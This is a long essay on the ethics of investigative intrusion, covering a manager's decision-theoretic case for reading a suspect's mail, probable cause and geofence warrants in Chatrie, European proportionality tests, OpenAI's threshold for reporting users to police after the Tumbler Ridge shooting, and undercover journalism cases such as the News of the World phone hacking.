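Nobody can measure wrongs precisely, but invented numbers can show how the considerations interact. Suppose we rate the wrong of dismissing an innocent employee at 100 and the wrong of keeping a leaker at 60. Reading the employee's mailbox would establish whether he is the leaker. We rate the wrong of reading it at 20 if he is innocent and at 5 rather than 0 if he is guilty, since even a leaker's mailbox contains letters unrelated to the leak.

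Let p be the chance that he is the leaker. Without more information, keeping him has an expected cost of 60p, and dismissing him 100(1 − p). At p = 0.2 these come to 12 and 80, so she should keep him. Knowing the truth would save her the expected loss of 12, so that is what the information is worth. Reading the mail has an expected cost of 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 5 = 17, so she should leave it alone. At p = 0.4 the information is worth 24 and the search costs 14, so she should read it. The two are equal when

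60p = 20(1 − p) + 5p, so p = 20/75, or about 0.27.

If his guilt doesn't reduce the wrong, the search costs 20 either way, and the break-even point rises to one third.

She could also ask him. Suppose the wrong of asking is 3, because it shows him that she suspects him, and asking has half the value of knowing, because he may lie or be unable to prove his innocence.

| Chance that he is the leaker | Value of knowing | Expected cost of reading | Net gain from reading | Net gain from asking |
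|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 12 | 17 | −5 | 3 |
| 0.4 | 24 | 14 | 10 | 9 |
| 0.7 | 30 | 9.5 | 20.5 | 12 |
| 0.95 | 5 | 5.75 | −0.75 | −0.5 |

At 0.4, someone who wants the best expected result will read the mail. Someone who follows a least-intrusive-means rule, which forbids a search when a milder method would do, may ask instead and accept a slightly worse result. But it isn't obvious that the rule applies, because asking achieves only half as much as reading the mail. Anyone who defends this rule has to say how well the milder method must work.

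The conflict often disappears if she can ask first and read later. Suppose asking settles the matter half the time, whether or not he is guilty, and otherwise leaves her where she was. At 0.4, asking does a wrong of 3, and there is an even chance that she must also read, which does a wrong of 14. She gets the full value of 24 for an average wrong of 10, which is better than either method alone. At 0.2 she should ask and then stop. But if a guilty man would use the warning to delete his messages, she can't ask first and still rely on reading them later.

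The last row of the table is disturbing. At 0.95, she is so sure of his guilt that neither method is worth using, and under the rule she should dismiss him without even asking. One in twenty employees in his position would be innocent, and they would seem to have grounds to complain about not getting a hearing. If people have a right that others inquire before condemning them, as *Do Your Homework!* argues, she owes him the question even if she expects to learn little from it.

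### Whether finding out is a duty at all

The calculation treats duties as amounts to be added up, and it isn't obvious that a theory based on duties can do this. Smith (2014) argues in *The Subjective Moral Duty to Inform Oneself before Acting* that theories on which duties depend on the agent's beliefs have a "fatal flaw", because they can't properly require people to gather information.

Smith concludes from the case of Devon, who can promise to feed a cat or a goldfish, that keeping a promise earns nothing, while breaking one loses something. If keeping the weightier promise earned more points, Devon should choose the cat merely because that promise would be worse to break. Smith also considers Claire, who has to lay off either Max or Mina. If Claire earned 2 points for dismissing the person she believes is less productive and 1 point for the fallback of dismissing Max, the more recent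 hire, she should investigate. But if her duties work like promises, she scores zero whether she investigates or not, provided she then does what her beliefs require.

Swenson accepts this about promises but not about Claire, whose fallback falls short of an ideal of justice. He compares an employer who pays a living wage with one who can't afford to and pays as much as she can. Neither does anything wrong, but something about the second case is regrettable. Devon doesn't fall short of an ideal by choosing the goldfish, since the ideal for promises is only to keep the ones you make.

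Lee-Stronach, in *Duty and Ignorance*, thinks the problem disappears once we allow for degrees of belief. Suppose Claire scores 0 for dismissing the right person and −1 for dismissing the wrong one. If she thinks Max and Mina are about equally likely to be the less productive, dismissing one of them now has an expected value of about −0.5. If an investigation would be 99% accurate, dismissing one afterwards has an expected value of about −0.01. So she should investigate, even though she never gets a positive score for doing her duty.

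This seems to be the better answer to Smith because it explains how much an investigation is worth, not just that it is worth something. It also shows that someone who believes in duties can use the manager's calculation.

### When the investigation itself breaks a duty

These theories diverge if Claire can compare Max and Mina only by reading their private mail. The scoring that Smith thinks belief-based theories must use penalises reading the mail but not staying ignorant. Such a theory would apparently favour ignorance however much depended on the answer. This looks more like another result of the flaw Smith describes than a defence of privacy.

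In a related case from Swenson, Daisy's daughter is seriously ill, and Daisy knows that if she researches clinics, she will find that the best one is far away. She will then have to take her daughter there and break a promise to give a lecture. Swenson says she should do the research, because getting her child the best care is a more significant ideal than keeping this promise. But the research itself wrongs nobody, and Daisy breaks her promise only later. To apply Swenson's principle to Claire, we have to ask which would be more regrettable, reading two people's private mail or laying off the better worker. Reading the mail seems worse to me as a way of settling an ordinary layoff, but the principle mostly restates that judgment without explaining it.

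Lee-Stronach uses this case against Swenson. Investigating brings Claire closer to the ideal of a just layoff in one respect, since she makes the effort to learn who is less productive. But she may not get closer overall, because the value of rewarding productivity may depend on having respected the employees' privacy. Similarly, promoting the best candidate does little for fairness if the panel chose her by reading everyone's diaries.

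If the breach is a wrong to be weighed against the benefit of reading the mail, Claire may read it as long as the breach is less than about 0.49 times as wrong as laying off the wrong person. But if the breach defeats the purpose of the comparison, reading the mail has no benefit to weigh against the wrong.

Lee-Stronach's own rule can also permit a search when it's unclear whether searching is better than not searching. The rule permits any action that isn't clearly worse than another, and it allows a person's confidence to cover a range of probabilities. Suppose the manager can say only that the chance of a leak is between 0.2 and 0.4. Reading the mail is better than leaving it alone at one end of the range and worse at the other, so the rule permits both. But many people would think the employee should get the benefit of the doubt when the manager is this unsure.

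### Cost, constraint and exclusion

If the wrong is simply weighed against the expected benefit, the manager may read the mail even when the benefit is only slightly greater. *Duty and Doubt* describes this permissiveness as typical of consequentialism, which judges acts by their results. Defenders of duty-based ethics hold that reducing the total number of wrongs does not always justify committing one.

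They could instead treat the employee's claim as a constraint that can be overridden only when much more is at stake. Suppose the benefit must be at least twice the wrong. The manager then needs a suspicion of about 0.44, so she may no longer search at 0.4. If the benefit must be four times the wrong, she may not read the mail however strongly she suspects him, because in this example the benefit never reaches that multiple. She could read it if the leak endangered lives, since the harm of keeping the leaker would then far exceed 60.

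Thomsen (2019), in *The teleological account of proportional surveillance*, argues against requiring such a surplus and counts surveillance as proportionate if it does at least as much good as bad. Thomsen concludes that we need only a necessity condition, with proportionality as a rough filter in practice. This conclusion has some merit, because a manager who compares every option, including doing nothing, will already reject a search that does more harm than good.

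But the manager estimates the numbers herself, and she is likely to overestimate both the chance that her suspicion is correct and the importance of her company's plans. Requiring the expected benefit of the search to exceed the wrong by some margin protects the employee against these errors. Someone who regards the wrong as a harm like any other, to be weighed against the benefit, could accept such a margin for this reason, so the two views may differ less in practice than in principle.

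A third approach is to bar the manager from using what she finds. Persson and Savulescu argue that acquiring information is not itself an action, though the means of getting it and the uses people make of it are. People can therefore have rights against certain means and uses, but not against the acquisition itself. If the manager may not use the contents of the mailbox, she has no reason to read it, because reading it has no value to weigh against the wrong of the search.

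But a complete bar would be absurd. Suppose she wrongly reads the mail and learns that he is innocent. She can hardly dismiss him anyway just because she wasn't supposed to know. It makes more sense to bar only uses that harm him, much as Hunt would let police recover a body but not let courts use it as evidence against the man who told them where it was.

With a one-sided bar, the search is worthless at 0.4, because she couldn't act on proof of guilt and would keep him whatever she found. At 0.7 she would dismiss him without a search, so searching the mailbox could save his job if he is innocent, and that chance is worth 30. But if she is searching only for his benefit, she can ask him whether he wants her to.

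### Consent and forfeiture

If the employee agrees to the search, he has little to complain about, provided he could have refused without looking guilty. His wife and his doctor haven't agreed to anything. A clause in his employment contract allowing searches also counts for something, though probably less than his permission for this particular search.

People can also lose a right without agreeing to give it up. In *Privacy Rights Forfeiture*, Hanin (2022) distinguishes waiver, which generally depends on what a person intends, from forfeiture, which usually happens against their intentions. In one example, Javier's friends walk past his open wall safe and see his baseball memorabilia. If he doesn't mind, he has waived his right to privacy about the contents, but if he forgot to close the door, he may have forfeited it.

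Hanin argues that people can forfeit their right to privacy through carelessness as well as wrongdoing. A person does so when she ignores a fairly substantial risk to her privacy, or fails to notice one she should have noticed, and doesn't take reasonable precautions. It must also be unduly burdensome for others to act as though she still had the right. A couple who quarrel loudly by an open window forfeit theirs, because passers-by would otherwise have to change their route or cover their ears.

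The condition about burdens matters because Hanin rejects the idea that careless people get what they deserve. If a woman sends you an email by mistake and calls you before you open it, you know what she wants and can easily leave it unread, so she probably keeps her right that you not read it. She might lose that right if this were the tenth time she had made the mistake.

This does little to justify the manager's search. A leaker who guards his mailbox hasn't been careless with his privacy, and she can respect it by not opening the mailbox. If he has forfeited any privacy, it is because he wronged the company, and the forfeiture seems to cover only the messages about the leak. Hanin adds that limits on the use of information can remain even after someone has forfeited privacy.

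An innocent person who merely looks guilty is a harder case. The philosopher Christopher Nathan imagines an artist who dresses as a bank robber and leaves a bank with a bag of her own money. He thinks police don't wrong her by acting on their reasonable mistake. Rønn and Lippert-Rasmussen (2020), in *Out of Proportion?*, reply with the case of Mary, who visits extremist websites to study how to prevent terrorism. They think surveillance would wrong her, because she isn't involved in any threat. An employee who meets an old friend from the rival firm is more like Mary than like the artist. He has done nothing to give up his privacy, so his complaint keeps its full weight of 20.

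### Guilt discovered afterwards

Suppose the manager reads the employee's mail at a suspicion of 0.2 and finds that he is the leaker. The search was still unjustified, even if he has only a small complaint about it, because she didn't know he was the leaker when she opened the mailbox. If she searched five employees under equal and independent suspicion, she could expect to catch one leaker, which is worth 60, and to commit wrongs that total 85.

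The calculation allows for this objection, because it weights his possible guilt by its prior probability. A stricter critic would say that she must treat him as innocent until she has evidence, and so should use the higher break-even point of one third. Both versions rule out the search at a probability of 0.2 and allow it at 0.4, so the choice between them matters only at some probabilities in between.

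The source of a manager's suspicion matters more. Smith argues in *The moral clout of reasonable beliefs* that what a person ought to do, in the sense that guides decisions, depends on what she actually believes, not on what it would be reasonable to believe. This seems to help justify a manager's search even when she suspects an employee because of his accent.

Smith can answer that many such decisions are wrong because they are hasty. In her example, Brad, a physician's assistant, is sure he remembers how to give a migraine drug and injects it without reading the label. The patient loses her arm. Brad acted wrongly even given his beliefs, because he knew the stakes and checking the label had no drawback. Likewise, the manager should first find out who had access to the leaked plans, which she can do without reading anyone's mail.

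That answer doesn't cover a prejudiced manager who has no further checks to make. Smith's view may still describe the best choice given the manager's own beliefs. But her prejudice harms the employee, so it seems fairer to decide what he can demand of her by asking what she had reason to believe.

### Deciding without looking

A manager who should not read the mail can still act cautiously. Suppose she shares sensitive plans with fewer people, which has a downside of 4 but reduces the damage from keeping a leaker from 60 to 20. At a suspicion of 0.4, her expected loss falls from 24 to 8, so she gains 12 after subtracting the downside. That is more than she would gain by either reading the mail or asking. The precaution also makes the search harder to justify, because knowing the truth is now worth only 8 and the downside of reading is still 14. She should therefore look for precautions that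 reduce the possible damage before she decides that she has to know.

The manager may still have to decide in ignorance, and some decisions made in ignorance are blameworthy. In *You Oughta Know*, Licon (2025) criticises people who avoid information because they expect it to move them to act better, such as Erica, who won't read about sweatshops because she loves her designer heels. Licon makes an exception for people who have a weightier duty not to acquire the knowledge, which could include a duty not to read someone's mail. But a manager who cites the employee's privacy and also avoids asking him, because he is her best salesman, is more like Erica.

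If her restraint is sincere, she is not to blame for her ignorance on either of the main views described in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2020). On the first, people are to blame for ignorance only if they knew they had to inform themselves better, and she had no duty to read the mail. On the second, they are to blame if their ignorance comes from a lack of moral concern, but she left the mail alone out of concern for him.

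The decision she then makes can also be right. Smith imagines a gunman who is about to force an examiner, Linda, to fire one of two guns at a student. He gives her a minute to find out which one is loaded, but she is too flustered to look, so she picks the gun whose type is slightly more likely to misfire. On Smith's view, she chooses rightly given what she believes, although she should have looked. If Linda's choice can be right even though she was wrong not to look, then surely the choice of someone who rightly refused to look can be right too.

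So if Claire can compare Max and Mina only by reading their private mail, she should follow the fallback rule and lay off Max. It would be a pity if he was the better worker, but he can't complain that she failed to find out unless he had offered to let her read his mail.

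## Probable cause, warrants and proportionality

The manager who suspects a leak decides for herself whether she is likely enough to be right, then opens the mailbox. American police looking for evidence of a crime generally need a warrant, because the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. To get one, they must describe the place they want to search and the things they hope to find, and persuade a magistrate who has no part in the investigation that they have enough evidence.

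These rules can't guarantee that a search is morally justified, but they guard against mistakes investigators tend to make. An officer who is too sure of himself has to convince somebody who doesn't share his hunch. If the warrant covers only the garage and he finds nothing there, he can't move on to the bedrooms and keep looking until he finds something.

### Reasonable suspicion and probable cause

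Police need only reasonable suspicion to stop someone briefly. In *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), a Cleveland detective watched two men take turns walking past a shop window and looking in, about a dozen times altogether. The Supreme Court held that he could stop them and pat them down for weapons because he had specific facts that suggested a robbery, rather than just a hunch.

Police generally need probable cause, a higher standard, for an arrest or a full search. Before searching a place, they must show a "fair probability" that it contains evidence of a crime, but the owner need not be a suspect. In 1978 the Court upheld a search of a student newspaper's office for photographs of people who had attacked police officers, although nobody accused the newspaper of anything.

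Courts refuse to turn either standard into a percentage. One reason is that the relevant frequencies are rarely known. Nobody knows, for example, what share of men who walk past a shop a dozen times are planning to rob it. If the law required 40%, officers would probably learn to write "40%" in their applications regardless of the evidence. A number could also justify searches based on statistics alone. If 45% of the flats in a building contained illegal drugs, a 40% threshold would let police search every flat, on evidence that doesn't distinguish one tenant from another. And the manager's break-even level of suspicion depended on what was at stake, so a single figure probably wouldn't suit every search. Without a number, though, two magistrates can treat the same evidence differently, and it is hard to show that either is wrong.

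The requirement to describe the place and the things is a response to general warrants. In 1763 the British government issued a warrant to arrest whoever had produced an issue of *The North Briton*, a paper that had attacked the king's ministers. The warrant named nobody, and officers arrested 49 people, including the politician John Wilkes, whose papers they seized. In the American colonies, customs officers had writs of assistance, which let them search any building for smuggled goods. People hated these powers because officers chose whom to search, needed no evidence against them and could go through everything they owned, so an innocent person could do nothing to avoid a search.

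### The phones near a credit union

In May 2019 an armed man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. Witness accounts and camera footage showed that he had come from the corner of a neighbouring church, apparently talking on a phone, but the police could find out nothing more. In June they obtained a geofence warrant, which orders a company to hand over data about every phone inside a boundary at a certain time. The boundary in this case was a circle with a 150-metre radius around the credit union. Google had this data because hundreds of millions of its users had turned on Location History, which recorded where their phones were about every two minutes.

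| Step | What Google gave the police | Phones |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Locations inside the circle, without names, from 30 minutes before the robbery to 30 minutes after | 19 |
| 2 | Locations anywhere, without names, over two hours | 9 |
| 3 | Names, email addresses and phone numbers | 3 |

One of the three was Okello Chatrie, whose phone had entered the circle about ten minutes before the robbery. He was later charged and tried to have the location data excluded from his case. In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), seven years after the robbery, six of the nine U.S. Supreme Court Justices agreed that obtaining the data had been a search.

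The ruling builds on two earlier cases. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), police attached a GPS tracker to a suspect's car for 28 days. The Court based its decision on the trespass to the car, but five Justices also thought that people can reasonably expect the police not to record all their movements. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), police obtained phone-company records that showed roughly where a robbery suspect's phone had been. The Court held that obtaining seven days of such records was a search. Following someone for that long used to take so much effort that police rarely did it, and the Court didn't want new technology to remove that protection.

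Google's Location History data were far more precise than the records in *Carpenter*. Those records placed a phone within an area of between an eighth of a square mile and four square miles, about 101 times a day. Location History could place it within about 20 metres, 720 times a day, and could show which floor it was on.

### Two hours of data, held by a company

The government argued that examining two hours of a person's movements reveals too little to count as a search. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the Court, replied that a single trip to a psychiatrist or a by-the-hour motel can reveal a lot. The police could also choose whichever two hours interested them from a record that covered everything. In any case, she wrote, an officer who opens a front door a crack and sees only the rug has still searched the house.

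The government conceded that tracking someone into a home would probably be a search, but pointed out that Chatrie hadn't gone home. Kagan answered that whether something is a search can't depend on what it finds. This seems right, and it matches the judgment about the manager who opens the mailbox on a weak suspicion and happens to catch the leaker.

The government also relied on the third-party doctrine, which the Court developed in the 1970s. Under this doctrine, people who voluntarily give information to a bank or a telephone company can't object under the Fourth Amendment if the company passes it to the police. Chatrie had turned on Location History, which many users never did. But Google prompted people repeatedly, warned Android users that their devices wouldn't "work correctly" without it, and didn't say in the prompt how often it would record them. The Court held that people don't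 give up their protection by doing ordinary things on a phone. Nissenbaum's theory supports this conclusion, because a police officer is a very different recipient from a company that recommends restaurants.

Justice Samuel Alito dissented, and Justices Clarence Thomas and Amy Coney Barrett each joined parts of his opinion. He thought that two hours of location data from around a public credit union revealed much less than the records in *Carpenter*, and that Location History, unlike the records a phone company keeps, was optional. His best point is that police don't need a warrant for bank records, which can also reveal which causes people support and which doctors they visit. This apparent inconsistency is at least as good a reason to protect bank records as to leave phones unprotected.

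Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed that there had been a search, but his reason was that the data were Chatrie's property, like a diary left with someone else. He asked why following a man digitally for an hour or two should be a search when an officer could tail him for just as long without conducting one. One answer is that an officer has to choose whom to follow, and can't go back three weeks in time to follow 19 strangers.

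The ruling will probably not help Chatrie, who pleaded guilty, because courts usually admit evidence if police relied in good faith on a warrant that turns out to be invalid. Google has stored Location History on users' own devices since July 2025 and says it can no longer answer geofence warrants, but other apps still collect people's locations. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) gives Starbucks as an example, and notes that it is still unclear whether anyone can write a valid geofence warrant.

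### Suspecting a group and suspecting its members

The Supreme Court left the appeals court to decide whether the warrant was valid. That depends largely on whether police need a good chance that the group includes the robber, or a good chance that each member is the robber.

Suppose there was a 60% chance that the robber's phone was among the 19. If nothing distinguished the phones, the chance that any given one was his was 0.6/19, or about 3%. Suppose the police had instead drawn a larger circle that contained 190 phones and had an 80% chance of including his. They would have been more likely to catch him, but each phone's chance of being his would have fallen to about 0.4%. So a wider search can look better justified if we consider only the chance that the group includes the robber, even though the case against each person in it is weaker.

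The government defended the warrant by arguing that there was probable cause to believe Google had information that would help solve the crime. In *United States v. Chatrie* (2022), the U.S. District Court instead required probable cause for each of the 19 users and found none, but it admitted the evidence because the police had acted in good faith. The court relied partly on a 1979 case in which police with a warrant to search a tavern and its bartender also searched the customers. The Supreme Court held in that case that being near a suspect is not enough to establish probable cause to search someone.

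In 2003, however, the Court allowed police to arrest all three men in a car after finding cocaine that none of them would claim. The cases differ because three men in a small car may well be working together, whereas people near the same credit union usually aren't.

Requiring probable cause of guilt for every user may be too strict, because police may search an innocent person's property for evidence. They could say they were searching Google's database, much as they once searched the student newspaper. But a database of hundreds of millions of people's movements contains something relevant to almost any crime. If that were enough to justify a search, the probable cause requirement would hardly ever prevent one.

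The district court described what the second step revealed about three of the nine users. One had been at a hospital before going to a house. Another drove from a house to a school and then to the credit union, and seems to have left about 18 minutes before the robbery. Google's location estimates are sometimes wrong by hundreds of metres, so a third may only have driven past. The data had no names, but a defence expert testified that he could have used tax records and social media to work out who these people probably were, much as the stranger found Ingrid. People caught up in such a search may never learn of it, and so may never have the chance to complain.

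The police had first asked for the additional data and names of all 19 users, and shortened the list only because Google insisted. No magistrate reviewed their choices. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, would have held the second and third steps unconstitutional for this reason. The lack of review is the most convincing objection to the warrant. Collecting an hour of location data without names is a fairly slight intrusion, and a 3% chance might justify it when the crime is an armed robbery. But tracing someone to a hospital or learning her name requires better evidence, and the police should have had to explain to a magistrate why they had picked her phone.

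Lower courts have disagreed about geofence warrants. In *Suppressed v. Suppressed* (2020), a U.S. District Court in Illinois approved one that covered six areas in an arson investigation. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit (2024) held that such warrants are general warrants and never valid. That seems too sweeping, because using several small areas can make a search more precise. There is more reason to suspect someone whose phone was at three fires on three different nights than someone who was once near a bank.

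### The European test of proportionality

European courts generally ask whether an intrusion is proportionate. In its fullest form, the test has four steps:

1. The intrusion must have a legitimate aim.
2. It must be suitable, meaning that it can help to achieve the aim.
3. It must be necessary, meaning that no less intrusive method would work as well.
4. Its cost to people's rights must not be excessive compared with the benefit.

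The Virginia warrant easily passes the first step, since catching an armed robber is a legitimate aim. It also passes the second, because the robber seemed to be using a phone. He might not have had Location History turned on, but a method can be suitable without being certain to work.

Necessity is harder to establish. The police had already tried milder methods, interviewing witnesses and watching the camera footage. But they could have asked for a shorter period or a smaller circle, and excluded people who left well before the robbery. They could have replied that the robber told the teller he had lookouts outside, and that one of them might have left early. Still, they would have had to make that argument about particular phones.

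At the last step of the four-step test, a court would weigh the benefit of solving an armed robbery against the harm to everyone in the data. It could reasonably approve the first step of the warrant but not the tracing of all nine users, and it would probably reject the whole warrant if the crime were a bicycle theft. The test therefore supports much the same conclusion as Jackson's objection, although she objected to the lack of a magistrate rather than to the balance of harms and benefits.

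American law gives less weight to the seriousness of the crime. Police need probable cause whether they are investigating a murder or a minor offence, and in 2001 the Supreme Court upheld the arrest of a Texas mother for not wearing a seat belt. American courts also don't usually ask whether a milder method would have worked, with exceptions such as wiretaps. In both respects the European test is closer to the reasoning that seemed right for the manager.

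Proportionality sets no fixed minimum of suspicion, so an important enough aim can justify monitoring people whom nobody suspects. The European Court of Human Rights accepted this in *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), a challenge to British surveillance that Edward Snowden had helped to expose. The court held that governments may intercept communications in bulk to protect national security if safeguards apply at every stage. In its view, the intrusion grows more serious between the first collection of messages and an analyst reading them.

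Britain still lost because a government minister, rather than an independent body, had authorised the interception, the warrant applications hadn't described the kinds of search terms to be used, and analysts hadn't needed separate approval beforehand for terms linked to particular people. Jackson found similar faults in Virginia. So even a court that allows bulk surveillance may require investigators to say what they are looking for and get independent approval.

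The best rule would probably combine proportionality with a minimum level of suspicion. Proportionality can rule out a large search for a petty crime, while the required suspicion can protect an individual even when the authorities think their aim is extremely important. This protection matters because the authorities, like the manager, tend to overestimate the importance of their aims.

### When a company sets the threshold

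Google did part of a magistrate's job when it made the police shorten their list. Companies also decide for themselves when to search their users' data and whether to tell the police what they find. The Fourth Amendment doesn't apply to them unless they act for the government, so OpenAI doesn't need a warrant to scan ChatGPT conversations.

In June 2025 OpenAI's systems flagged an account belonging to Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that OpenAI banned the account but didn't tell the police. On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar killed eight people, injured about 25 and then killed herself.

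OpenAI confirmed that its staff had considered a referral and decided against it, according to CP24 (2026). The company said the account hadn't met its threshold of "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a campaign page by the law firm Edelson, says that about a dozen employees reviewed the account and some wanted to contact the police.

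The shooting doesn't prove that the decision was wrong, because the decision has to be judged by what the staff knew in June. OpenAI also had a real reason for caution, since an unannounced police visit is distressing for a young person. Suppose one in 500 users who write about shooting people will go on to do it. If OpenAI reported them all, then for every future shooter, police would visit 499 people who were writing stories or letting off steam. Many of us would accept 499 tactful conversations for a good chance of preventing a massacre, but not 499 armed raids. The right threshold for reporting therefore depends partly on how police will respond to a referral.

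The word "imminent" is the weakest part of OpenAI's rule. Imminence makes sense as a condition for using force, because if an attack isn't imminent there is time to find out more. A referral is a way of finding out more, so it is most useful while there is still time. Banning Van Rootselaar's account didn't provide that information. She opened a second one, which OpenAI discovered only after the police had named her, according to CFJC Today's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026).

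In a February letter to the Canadian government after the shooting, OpenAI promised a direct point of contact for Canadian police (Shankar, *OpenAI pledges to improve safety measures following B.C. shooting*, 2026). It also said that under its revised rules it would have sent the flagged messages to the police (Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter’s messages*, 2026). In October it announced that ChatGPT would give more guarded answers when recent chats showed warning signs of violence (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits*, 2026).

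OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no baseline for comparison. Regular reports are due to begin in early 2027. To be useful, they would need to show how many referrals led police to a real danger and how many led them to somebody harmless. A magistrate can refuse a weak warrant application, but nobody independent can stop OpenAI from reporting a user by mistake.

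British Columbia sued OpenAI in September over the Tumbler Ridge shooting, for failing to notify the authorities (Moon, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026). Sharma notes that no court has ever applied a duty to warn the police to an AI company (*B.C. sues OpenAI*, 2026). On 7 December OpenAI asked the courts to dismiss this and related suits. It argued that it lacks the special duty of a psychotherapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person, and said that ChatGPT had refused the shooter's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits*, 2026).

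The comparison with a therapist is only partly convincing. A therapist knows her patient, while OpenAI sees fragments of what a huge number of strangers type. But once its employees have read one person's messages and discussed calling the police, that person is no longer just one user among many. The refusals don't settle the matter either, because a user who keeps asking after hundreds of refusals may be more worrying than one who gives up.

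If courts impose a duty to warn, companies will have a strong reason to report too many people, since a missed attack could cost them far more than a needless police visit. If a government ordered companies to scan conversations and report what they found, the companies would arguably be searching on its behalf. In the United States, the Fourth Amendment could then apply to those searches.

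## Journalism and open-source investigation in the public interest

A reporter who hears that a supermarket is selling rotten meat can't ask a magistrate for a warrant to search it. If she takes a job there under false pretences and films behind the counter, she and her editor have authorised the search themselves. They will usually say it was in the public interest. The public interest has to mean more than public curiosity, since plenty of people would want to read a film star's text messages.

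### The test for going undercover

Many British newspapers and magazines have agreed by contract to follow the Editors' Code of Practice, which the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO) enforces. The current text, the Editors' Code of Practice Committee's *The Code in full* (2025), forbids reporters to use hidden cameras, intercept messages or access digital information without consent. It allows exceptions in the public interest, for instance to expose a crime, protect public health or stop an organisation from misleading people. The Editors' Code of Practice Committee's *The Editors' Codebook* (2026) lists questions that an editor should ask first, which amount to five conditions:

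1. The investigation serves a specific public interest.
2. The editor already has credible evidence that it will uncover something, and the evidence covers everyone she is investigating.
3. She can't get the material openly.
4. The deception or intrusion is in proportion to the public interest.
5. She has kept a record of how she reached her decision.

An editor can breach the code even if she publishes nothing, so she must justify the search itself. She is also responsible for what freelances and agents do, and couldn't blame a subcontractor as Hewlett-Packard's executives did. If the investigation finds something, she must decide separately whether to publish it.

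Ofcom's *Section eight* (2021) sets similar rules for British broadcasters, but one condition is looser. Secret filming normally has to be necessary to "the credibility and authenticity of the programme". A television producer who already has good witnesses and lacks only pictures might meet that condition, whereas a newspaper editor would have to explain why the witnesses weren't enough.

### Fishing expeditions

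In December 2010, reporters from The Daily Telegraph posed as constituents and secretly recorded Liberal Democrat ministers at the surgeries where MPs meet local people. Conservative ministers and others had told the paper that Liberal Democrats privately disliked policies of the two parties' coalition government. One of the ministers, Vince Cable, was deciding whether Rupert Murdoch's News Corporation could take over the broadcaster BSkyB. He told the reporters he had "declared war on Mr Murdoch", and he lost his role in the decision.

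In May 2011 the Press Complaints Commission, IPSO's predecessor, still ruled against the paper in *Liberal Democrat Party v The Daily Telegraph*. The Telegraph had heard general reports of discontent but apparently nothing specific about what any of these ministers had said. Its reporters visited ten of them and asked each much the same questions, to see who would say something newsworthy. They hadn't set out to investigate the BSkyB bid, so Cable's remark about it couldn't justify recording him.

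Moore (2011), in *Telegraph and Lib Dems welcome PCC precedent unlikely to have wider impact*, thought the Press Complaints Commission would have found the case much harder if it had concerned only Cable, because the Telegraph could have claimed to have a tip about him from a confidential source. According to LSE's *The messy reality of law privacy and media freedom*, all politicians have private views that differ from their public ones. Suspecting a politician of this is therefore a poor reason to record them, just as the share of flats that contain drugs is a poor reason to search a particular flat.

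After the suicide of Olive Cooke, a charity campaigner who had received a great many requests for donations, The Sun sent a reporter to a training day at a call centre. The company had worked for three of the charities that had contacted her. The reporter found nothing illegal, and The Sun said so in its article. IPSO rejected the company's complaint because the paper had a specific reason to look there, had used little deception and had investigated sales techniques rather than anyone's private life. It added that lawful practices could still be relevant to a debate about whether the law was strict enough.

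So the Telegraph lost even though it helped to expose a minister's bias, and The Sun won even though it found no lawbreaking. That seems right if we are judging the decision to investigate, since neither editor knew the result when making it. But the test makes it hard to investigate wrongdoing that nobody has yet noticed. A reporter can often avoid this problem by first reading accounts and court files and talking openly to former employees, then going undercover only if these sources point to a particular person.

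### Voicemail at the News of the World

In April 2002 Neville Thurlbeck, a senior journalist at the News of the World, had the private investigator Glenn Mulcaire listen to the voicemail of Milly Dowler, a missing 13-year-old. Mulcaire heard a message from an employment agency in Telford inviting her to an interview. The agency had dialled the wrong number, but the paper didn't know that and sent a team of reporters to find Milly, who was already dead. The paper told the police about the message only when it realised it wasn't going to find her.

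The Independent's *Hacking trial* also reports the accusation that journalists had given her family false hope by deleting messages. The police could not establish this, because the phone company's system also deleted messages automatically.

Finding a missing child is as strong a reason as any for hacking a phone, and Mulcaire claimed he had believed he was helping the police. But the police could access the voicemail lawfully, so the paper failed the condition about other means. The paper's delay in telling the police was worse, because if the girl had been alive and in danger in Telford, it would have kept her rescuers away. The judge, whose remarks appear in Press Gazette's *Mr Justice Saunders' phone-hacking trial sentencing remarks in full* (2014), concluded that the paper wanted the credit for finding her to sell more copies.

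Most of the hacking had no such purpose. Between 2002 and 2006 the paper's staff and Mulcaire hacked phones many thousands of times. They hacked Laura Rooney's phone because she shared a surname with a famous footballer. They hacked the phone of a woman in the home secretary's office to support a false rumour that she was having an affair with him. They listened to messages from doctors' surgeries. Because the targets' friends and relatives didn't know how the paper was getting its stories, they began to suspect one another of selling them.

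Nobody at the trial suggested any of this was justified. In July 2014 the judge sentenced Andy Coulson, the former editor, to 18 months in prison, and Thurlbeck and the former news editor Greg Miskiw to six months each. Mulcaire, who had already served a sentence in 2007, received a suspended one.

### Behind the counter at Food Lion

In early 1992, producers at the American network ABC heard that Food Lion supermarkets were grinding out-of-date beef into fresh beef, bleaching meat to remove the smell and putting new dates on old products. Two reporters, Lynne Dale and Susan Barnett, applied for jobs there with false names, references and work histories. Barnett worked at a deli counter for two weeks and Dale wrapped meat for one. They recorded about 45 hours of footage with cameras and microphones hidden on their bodies, and ABC broadcast some of it that November.

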